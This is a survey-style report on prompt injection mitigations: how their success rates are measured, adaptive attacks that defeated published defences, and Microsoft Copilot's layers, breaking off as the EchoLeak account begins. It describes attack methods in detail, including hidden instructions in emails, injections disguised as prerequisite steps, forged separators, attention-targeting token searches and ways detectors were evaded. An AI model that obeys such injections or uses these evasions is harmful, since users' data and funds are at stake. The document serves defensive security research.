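# How well prompt injection mitigations work in production systems

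## Prompt injection, its mitigations and how their success is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that, when the model reads it, makes the model follow instructions that neither its developer nor its user authorized. When the term was coined in 2022, the usual damage was an embarrassing answer from a chatbot. Companies have since turned language models into agents, which use tools to send mail, run code, browse the web and fill in forms. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a warning by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), that an injection which once spoiled an answer can now set off a chain of real actions.

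Vendors respond with mitigations, which are meant to make prompt injection succeed less often or do less harm. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported much lower attack success rates for its browser agent but added that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk. If no mitigation prevents every attack, it matters how much protection each one provides, against which attackers, and how much it disrupts ordinary work.

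Suppose the developer of an email assistant gives the model a standing instruction, called the system prompt, to write three-sentence summaries and nothing else. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model breaks this rule and writes a poem. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read while working for someone else. For example, a supplier sends the user an email about a late delivery and adds a line, in white text on a white background, asking any AI reading the message to describe the supplier as punctual. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads the hidden line along with the rest of the email and praises the supplier's punctuality.

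That example is harmless because the assistant can only write summaries. Anthropic describes a more serious version, in which hidden text instructs an agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts the replies its user wanted. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". It is the main worry for products because it harms users who have done nothing wrong, and a single poisoned web page can reach every agent that visits it. Direct and indirect prompt injection both differ from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce material that its developer has forbidden, but some published rates combine all three.

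### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining the fixed words of a command to whatever a visitor typed into the search box. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by their own command, the database receives a single string, parses it and runs both parts.

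Parameterized queries solved SQL injection. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the search term, and the database parses the command's structure from that query alone. The program sends the search term separately, and the database treats it only as a value, so no characters in it can change the command.

A language model has no separate slot for data. Software turns the system prompt, the user's request and any email the model is given into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can place markers between the parts, and training can teach a model to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and both methods make the model more likely to treat the parts differently but don't guarantee it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band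 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, say databases can separate code from data because their parsers tell them apart, while natural language has no formal grammar that would let a parser do the same. Even with better markers, a rule to ignore every instruction in the data would break the product, because people often want an assistant to act on what an email asks, for example by answering a meeting request.

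In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because experienced web developers who accept it will expect a similar fix, and he thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He instead proposes the security literature's model of a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends that operators reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

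This argument is based on how the models work. It gives good reason to doubt any product that promises to stop prompt injection, but it provides no estimate of how often attacks on a well-defended model will succeed, which has to be measured by testing. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that measures inside the model offer no guarantee, not that they always fail.

### Four families of mitigation

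Prompting changes the text that surrounds the untrusted content. A developer can warn the model in the system prompt, or use spotlighting, which marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Prompting takes little effort to implement and can be used with a model that someone else trained.

One mitigation is to train the model to resist prompt injections. During reinforcement learning, for instance, Anthropic exposes Claude to injections planted in simulated web pages and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Only those who can train the model can do this, so everyone else depends on the resistance it already has.

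Detectors are models or rules that flag content as a likely injection, usually before the main model acts on it. Vendors also call them classifiers, probes, shields or guardrails. When a detector flags content, the system may block it, alert the model or call in a person. David C advises against detectors that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword a request.

External enforcement leaves the model unchanged and uses ordinary software between the model and the outside world to apply fixed rules about which actions and data flows are allowed, regardless of the model's output. The NCSC statement emphasizes this approach most. It cites a principle from a public exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access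 to tools that the stranger should not use.

Products usually combine several mitigations. Prompting, training and detectors lower the chance that the model follows an attacker's instructions, and external enforcement reduces the harm if it does.

### What the rates count

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, but the term covers several measures. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. Success per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is one combination of a task, an environment and an attacker's goal. Success within k attempts is the per-scenario rate with the number of attempts, k, stated. Every per-scenario rate depends on k, so it means little unless k is known.

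The share of attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and a vendor could truthfully report either. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model), Anthropic reports a browser test with 389 scenarios and ten attack texts for each. Against the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering) and no added safeguards, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios.

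The attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security firm, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. By that strict standard, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The rate also depends on which injections are counted. Anthropic's browser test excludes those the model never encountered. This is reasonable because models take different routes through a website, but it makes the rate hard to compare with one that counts every injection planted.

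Two other measures track how much a mitigation interferes with normal use. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the mitigation switched on. An attack success rate is of little use to a buyer without a utility figure, because an assistant that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections when attacks are rare. If a company's assistant reads 100,000 emails a week and one of them carries an injection, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% raises about 1,000 false alarms to catch at most one attack.

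### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks. It is inexpensive to run, repeatable, and lets researchers compare mitigations against the same attacks. Much of the academic evidence comes from AgentDojo, a public test environment that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work. AgentDojo gives an agent tools and 97 user tasks. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and plants an injection in data the agent will read while doing the task. Each run therefore shows whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

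Replayed attacks were written before the mitigation they test, so they are not tailored to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the injection in response to how the mitigation behaves. For example, an attacker who learns that a detector reacts to commands will phrase the next injection as a remark. Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 4.5 that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security", and when researchers attacked twelve published mitigations adaptively, most of them failed more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues argue that people misread static tests, which measured resistance to a known set of attacks, as showing resistance to attackers. The same group ran a hand-written adaptive attack inside AgentDojo, so the environment is not at fault, and knowing that a mitigation was "tested on AgentDojo" is not enough to tell whether the test was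 static.

Tests also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internal weights and can calculate which changes of wording make the wanted output more likely. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access to the weights may still know about the mitigation. For example, they may know from a commercial model's documentation that a detector scans incoming mail, and may buy an account to practise on. In their threat model, Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's design, including any mitigation, but cannot alter the weights or the enforcement software. That seems the right assumption for a product on public sale.

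### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more, so it matters how risk grows with repetition. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent and all had the same chance, every one of k attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Anthropic's launch chart for Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to check the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. With extended thinking, the model's attack success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same values. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts about 38% for ten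 attempts, slightly above the reported rate, and 99% for a hundred, far above it.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. If an attack on scenario i succeeds with probability p_i on each attempt, the reported rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all scenarios, which can never exceed what the formula gives for the average p. Attacks on the easy scenarios succeed early, and later successes there add nothing to the count, while attacks on the hard ones mostly keep failing. A crude model, in which attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and succeed with probability 7.5% per attempt in the other 63%, predicts rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones.

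The three published figures don't establish that 37% of scenarios are safe. They fit equally well with a model in which each attempt has a 7.8% chance of success in 60% of scenarios and a 0.08% chance in the other 40%. The predictions of this model and one with 37% safe scenarios differ only at higher numbers of attempts than the published figures cover.

| Attempts | Reported | All scenarios equally hard | 37% of scenarios immune | 40% of scenarios nearly immune |
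|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | none | 100% | 63% | 82% |

So the success rate at one number of attempts does not determine the rate at another. The browser test shows the same clustering. If all scenarios were alike, a 6.40% success rate per attempt would imply 48% within ten attempts, but Anthropic found 18.77%. Adaptive attackers have the opposite effect, because they learn from failure and do better on later attempts. They could in principle succeed more often than the formula predicts.

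The three figures come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark described in the Opus 4.5 system card, on which Gray Swan measured attack success at one, ten and a hundred attempts. The attacks come from a public contest, and Gray Swan kept those that had worked against several models. People had refined them against live systems, but they were replayed against Opus 4.5 rather than adapted to it, so the test was hard but static. The card reports results for indirect prompt injection alone and for a version that adds direct injection and jailbreaking, where success rates are higher throughout.

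The 63.0% very probably belongs to the combined version. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports 16.5% for Opus 4.5 within a hundred attempts on indirect injection alone, over 19 scenarios. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in between, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 16.5% is therefore the more relevant figure for someone running an email assistant, whose attackers are outsiders. Narisetty and colleagues misattribute all three figures to a test of coding agents with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool. For that test, the system card gives 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% within 200. The three figures also describe a model from November 2025. In its system card for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gain in agentic safety over Claude Opus 4.8 was in prompt injection robustness.

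### Three claims that need different evidence

A vendor who says a mitigation works may mean that it blocks known attacks, resists adaptive attackers, or limits the harm when an attack succeeds. Good results against replayed attacks from AgentDojo or ART are adequate evidence that a mitigation blocks known attacks. This evidence is useful because many real attackers will copy attacks that have worked elsewhere.

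Showing that a mitigation resists adaptive attackers requires a test in which a capable attacker who knows the mitigation has time and many attempts to get around it. Even then, the result holds only for that attacker and that number of attempts. A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak, so the description of the attacker matters as much as the rate.

The harm a successful attack can do depends on the whole system, and attack success rates don't measure it. The relevant evidence is a description of what the agent can still do once an attacker controls the model: which data it can read, where it can send them, and whose approval it needs. Willison, who thinks developers should assume a motivated attacker will get through, calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The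 email assistant that can only write summaries for its user lacks the third, so the supplier's line of white text can at worst mislead the reader. Removing one element is only a rule of thumb, however. Fogel pointed to research in which attacks worked with only two of the three present, and to cases where a list of pre-approved commands made the attack easier because it included the commands the attacker needed.

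## Twelve published mitigations tested again by adaptive attackers

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested twelve mitigations. Most of these had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack method for each mitigation and used it to revise their injections repeatedly. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the lead authors, had helped design StruQ, one of the mitigations tested.

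Ten of the twelve mitigations are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaking, and the attacks on them succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases.

### The attack loop

Every attack in the study follows the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the method that produces the next candidates. Suppose the goal is to make an email assistant forward a file to a stranger. If one candidate does nothing and another gets the assistant to open the file without sending it, the attacker keeps the second and tries variations on it. Nasr and colleagues think existing attack ideas are strong enough when applied patiently, and they do not claim the loop is new. They also think a mitigation that fails against any version of the loop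 is not robust.

The gradient version is a white-box attack. The researchers consider it unreliable for language models and used it only against RPO, so none of their prompt injection results depend on it.

In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker is a language model. In each session, it sends a candidate attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and updated the model's weights to favor attacks that scored well. They also gave the model the methodology section of the paper describing the mitigation.

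The search version does not change the attacking model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the target's responses to earlier candidate attacks and writes eight new ones, and a separate model grades each result from 1 to 10. A program keeps a varied pool of good candidates to prevent the search from narrowing to one idea too early. Each scenario had a limit of 800 queries to the target.

The human version was an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a mitigation was in place.

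### What the attacks achieved

The table below covers the ten prompt injection mitigations. Unless a row notes otherwise, the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the researchers used the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, so the adaptive figures show the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded within 800 attempts. The static figures come from one standard injection template that ships with AgentDojo.

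| Mitigation | How it works | Original or static rate | Adaptive rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
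| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | detector that runs the agent twice | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign (its own model) | training | 2% in its paper, 5% here | 96% | 73% |
| StruQ (its own model) | training | near 0% for handwritten attacks | 100%, by reinforcement learning | not tested |
| DataSentinel | detector with a secret key | almost no missed injections | bypassed in every case, by reinforcement learning | not tested |

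Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. This is accurate, but the 1% makes the mitigations look more effective against static attacks than they were. It matches a run that added spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model that already resisted the static attack 95% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so an adaptive attacker had little protection to remove.

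The choice of model can completely hide a mitigation's weakness. On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, even without a mitigation, so a developer who used it to test any of these products on that model would have learned nothing about the product. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no mitigation, 47% with spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI. The researchers conclude that prompting makes a model no more robust than it is without protection. The drop from 75% to 47% does not fit that conclusion well, although the figures come from single runs of an attack whose results vary a lot between runs.

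PIGuard did best in the table, but with either PIGuard or Protect AI switched on, the agent completed only 39% of legitimate tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard barely reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, but it stopped almost no attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025) found that an earlier version of PromptGuard caught every injection tested but also flagged 84% to 89% of harmless items.

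Human participants did better than the search on the 29 combinations of scenario, mitigation and model that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the participants, because many people could try each combination and the search had only one run at it. Among the participants who attempted all 29, the best had a 75% success rate.

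Most submissions still failed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a mitigation and 0.4% with MELON. A mitigation can therefore cut the success rate per submission by a factor of almost 30 and still fail in every scenario once enough people try. Spotlighting appeared to raise the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.8% to 43.7%, though differences in who attempted which challenge could explain the increase.

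### Why the injections got through

The injections that got past prompting presented the attacker's action as a step that had to come first, such as a registration or an access check, and rarely asked the agent to abandon the user's request. Repeating the request does not help against this, because an agent trying to finish the task will carry out what looks like a prerequisite. *MetaPI* (2026), which describes a way of building injection benchmarks, reports a related weakness in which an attacker supplies a false value, such as a "corrected" account number. The agent may use that value in a tool call the user did ask for, even while treating the injected text as data.

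Detectors failed because the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes. Out of context, a policy reminder or a message from an event organizer contains little that looks suspicious, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

DataSentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. DataSentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably changed its behavior. The reinforcement learning attack produced wording that passed this check but redefined the task for the main model. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no mitigation.

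MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the content the agent read and not from the user. *MELON* (2025) reports that static attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 0.24% of cases on average. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search reached a 76% success rate without using any information about MELON, because it found by chance injections that worked only when the user's real request was present. When they described MELON to the attacking model, it soon wrote injections that applied only outside a summarizing task, and the rate rose to 95%.

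### Limits of the comparison

Nasr and colleagues tested each mitigation separately, whereas products usually combine several. They write that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they publish no rates for those. The closest evidence is a set of runs that placed the AgentDojo mitigations around Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. Behind Model Armor, the search succeeded in 82% of scenarios on both ordinary Llama and Meta SecAlign. The added training did raise the median number of queries before the first success from 22 to 70, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded. These results don't show how a product with four or five layers, account bans and human monitoring would fare.

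The rates also can't be used to rank the mitigations, because the researchers followed each original paper's own test where they could. Success against StruQ means making a model print a chosen word, for example, while success in AgentDojo means making an agent act. The researchers warn against comparing the rates for this reason. They also left out mitigations that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because that design would block their attack in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore provides evidence about prompting, training and detectors, but little about external enforcement.

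### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign are attempts to train a model to keep instructions and data apart. The approach matters beyond these two systems because OpenAI's instruction hierarchy similarly trains a model to rank its developer's instructions above those in other text.

*StruQ* (2024) reserves a few special tokens to separate instructions from data. It fine-tunes a model on clean examples, in which the model follows the user's instruction, and contaminated examples, in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. In use, a filter deletes the reserved tokens from incoming data so that an attacker cannot forge a separator.

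*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the borders and the filter but changes the training. It pairs each contaminated example with a wanted answer, which follows the user, and an unwanted answer, which follows the injection. It then uses direct preference optimization to make the wanted answer more likely relative to the unwanted one.

StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to almost nothing. With StruQ, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 97% to 9% on one model but only from 100% to 36% on another, and the StruQ paper called for more research. The SecAlign paper reported success rates for optimized attacks that were less than a quarter of StruQ's, and described this as a hint that secure language models might be possible.

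Jia and colleagues objected that both teams had mainly tested one injected instruction, an order to print a fixed word. They retested the released models with many different injected tasks. They automated the attack with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a short string of tokens to an injection and repeatedly swaps single tokens for others that make the attacker's desired output more likely. They also adapted GCG to the mitigation. Its filter removes only the exact reserved tokens, so they forged borders from the tokens in the model's vocabulary whose internal representations were closest to those of the reserved tokens.

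The next table gives their results on seven language tasks, including summarizing and spam detection. All scores run from 0 to 1. The attack scores measure how well the model performed the attacker's task.

| Model | Handwritten attack | GCG | Adapted GCG | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| With StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

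SecAlign did worse on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.72 under GCG and 0.88 under the adapted version. The GCG samples were small, with 50 and 25 cases. The original papers had reported no loss on ordinary tasks, but they had compared the trained and untrained models with an older, weaker model, which both beat about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared SecAlign's model directly with the one it was built from, a judging model preferred the SecAlign model's answers only 36% of the time.

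The retest also included GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. It remained useful for ordinary tasks, but a handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that GCG had failed so thoroughly in SecAlign's original tests because of a weakness in the attack. GCG uses gradients to guess which token swaps are worth trying. The researchers replaced those guesses with random ones on 50 examples and, after averaging over several runs, saw almost no difference, so SecAlign had resisted something close to random search.

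They then built an attack aimed at attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. For a single attention component, let a_j be the share of attention on token j and J the positions of the injected instruction. The attack searches for added tokens that minimize

1 − Σ_{j ∈ J} a_j,

which reaches zero when the component attends to nothing but the injection. The full attack sums this over all components and gives more weight to those that most affect the wanted output. Finally, it hands the resulting tokens to GCG as a starting point. If the model attends only to the attacker's instruction, it has no competing instruction to follow.

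With 25 added tokens, this attack succeeded against SecAlign in 57.5% of 40 cases on a Llama 3 model and 77.5% on a Mistral model, compared with 32.5% and 57.5% for ordinary GCG. Increasing the number of added tokens from 20 to 35 was enough to raise GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 12.5% to 45%, and an attacker who controls a whole web page has no reason to use only 20.

Pandya and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the entire prompt, which they concede is often unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues defeated the same type of training without gradients or nonsense strings. Their attacking model imitated the style of a system prompt inside the data, which worked in every StruQ case they tried. In image recognition, they note, training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones, and only generating fresh attacks throughout training produced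 meaningful robustness.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried to build on that lesson. They attribute the failures to training examples based on a few templates. Their method, RETA, rewards an attacking model for finding varied injections and trains the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. They report that none of six adaptive attacks exceeded a 10% success rate. They tested their own defense, as the designers of SecAlign and MELON did for their early results, so outside tests will matter more.

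He and colleagues also tested seven older mitigations on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the strongest static attack on each mitigation succeeded in 21.7% of cases, and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

### How much access an attacker needs

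The main objection to all this work is that real attackers lack such access and computing power. A criminal who plants an injection in a web page usually can't see a detector's confidence score, read the agent's reasoning or make 800 attempts on one victim.

Nasr and colleagues say they tested whether the mitigations work and did not study how hard each one is to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. Some mitigations legitimately rely on attacks requiring too much computation, as encryption does, but they don't think a mitigation qualifies if a group of rented processors can defeat it in a day. This is a sound reason to reject a claim of robustness, but the operator of an email assistant can't use it to estimate how often attacks will succeed in practice.

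The paper's data are stronger evidence against the computing half of the objection than its argument is. Standard GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimize one short string. The median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and mitigation, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. An attacker could practice on their own account.

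It is also getting easier for attackers to learn how a mitigation works. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, gave AI coding assistants such as Claude Code the source code of DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. DRIFT plans an agent's actions in advance and checks each step against the plan. The assistants found the hidden prompts and assumptions in the code and wrote plain-language attacks that raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. This method requires the source code, so the result applies most directly to companies that deploy open-source mitigations unchanged.

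The hardest test of the objection, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026), gives the attacker almost no access. The attacker doesn't know which mitigation is running or what the user will ask, and sees only how many times an injection succeeded. A language model uses the scores of earlier injections to guess what is blocking them and write a new one, and repeats this six times. *AutoDojo* tests ten mitigations on five models and reports the share of cases in which the final injection works, with one attempt per case.

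On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. The attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a language model that deletes suspected injections. With only two rounds of revision, AutoDojo still succeeded 26.0% of the time against PIGuard. Its success rate fell to 23.4% when the attacking model also received PIGuard's internal scores, because the model focused on evading the detector and wrote injections that were less persuasive to the agent.

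These rates are far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two studies measure different things. In AutoDojo, one text has to work on many users with different requests, while the earlier search could tailor up to 800 attempts to a single scenario. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to white-box access in the earlier study. That explanation is misleading for the earlier study's AgentDojo results, because the search used no weights or gradients, although it did see detector scores and the agent's responses.

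The objection is partly right. Limited access greatly lowers the attack success rate, and on newer models it can bring it close to zero. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 5.1% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no mitigation was only 1.8%, so most of that protection came from the model. The detectors' original claims still don't hold, since an attacker with few resources and almost no information raised the measured success rate on GPT-4o mini from 0% to more than a quarter of cases.

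AutoDojo's attack on a banking agent shows why detectors can miss injections. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker has changed the bill to name the attacker's account. No sentence in the bill reads like a command, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays. Vague requests made such attacks easier. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, the injections succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole task, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only four user tasks, but the same pattern appeared with other detectors.

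Mitigations that restrict the agent's actions resisted attacks much better. On GPT-4o mini, none of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and they did no better than the static attack against Progent and ROPE, which let through 7.7% and 4.4% respectively. ROPE blocks a payment if the account number came from untrusted content, even if the bill looks legitimate. AutoDojo shares some authors with ROPE, and it optimized its attacks on Progent against a stand-in for one of Progent's components, so a better-prepared attacker might do somewhat more damage. The mitigations also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 66.7% with no mitigation to 63.2% with Progent, 59.6% with ROPE and 26.3% with CaMeL.

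## Microsoft 365 Copilot: input filters and the EchoLeak vulnerability

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open, adds relevant passages to the model's input, and writes an answer. Anyone can send the employee an email, so an attacker's text can reach the model alongside the company's confidential documents. Copilot combines several mitigations, whereas Nasr and colleagues published attack success rates only for mitigations tested alone or in pairs. In June 2025, security researchers described step by step how a single email got past every mitigation in its way.

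### The layers Microsoft describes

A month later, Microsoft (2025) described its mitigations, dividing them into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic mitigations where possible, but it uses both types because it regards deterministic detection of injections as an unsolved research problem.

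The probabilistic layers are carefully written system prompts, spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields. Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Microsoft also sells it to other developers, who must decide how their application responds when the detector flags something. Copilot blocks malicious user prompts and ignores instructions that it detects in retrieved content.

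The deterministic layers limit what a successful injection can do. Copilot can open only what its user can open, and administrators can block its access to labeled files. Microsoft blocks some kinds of links and images in answers, because a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

Microsoft says it does not rely on stopping every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one does not harm customers. It gives no attack success rate for Copilot in the post or in its security documentation. It does report in the documentation that it hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot and fixed the problems the firm found.

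### Three forms of spotlighting

Microsoft researchers developed spotlighting, and *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. In all of them, the system prompt tells the model how to recognize the untrusted text and not to obey anything in it.

Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a marker throughout it, usually in place of the spaces, so a line in an email might become "The^invoice^is^due^on^Monday". Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, in which "Monday" becomes "TW9uZGF5". A capable model can read base64 directly, and no part of the encoded text looks like an ordinary instruction.

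The researchers tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents. Each contained a variation of one simple attack, which told the model to answer with only a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, and their rates are shares of the 1,000 documents.

Without spotlighting, 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. When GPT-4 did the question answering, 1.0% succeeded with datamarking.

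Hines and colleagues summarize their results as a fall in attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding achieved that on both tasks, but they advise against using it with that model because the model makes so many errors reading encoded text. They recommend datamarking as a minimum, because it did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, and encoding for the most capable models, because GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

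They recommend against delimiting because an attacker who learns the marker can write it into the email and appear to end the untrusted section. Datamarking that only replaces spaces has no effect on an attack written without spaces. To make markers hard to forge, the software can pick a new one at random for every request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/N^k. For five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

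The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If an attacker sent text already in ROT13, the software would turn it back into plain instructions. This would not happen with Base64, because encoding text a second time does not decode it.

An unguessable marker only stops attackers from forging it, however. The model can see exactly where the untrusted text begins and ends and still follow instructions inside it. Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting only against a fixed set of simple attacks, and they wrote that they did not clearly understand why it works. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later succeeded against it in 99% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) partly explains why spotlighting works. In Google's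 experiments, inserted markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. This suggests weaker protection against attacks in some languages, and would also explain why the method did so well against a few stock phrases.

### From an email to an outside server

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a way to extract company data through Copilot by sending one email. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, only keep using Copilot for ordinary work. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got through each layer of Copilot's defenses.

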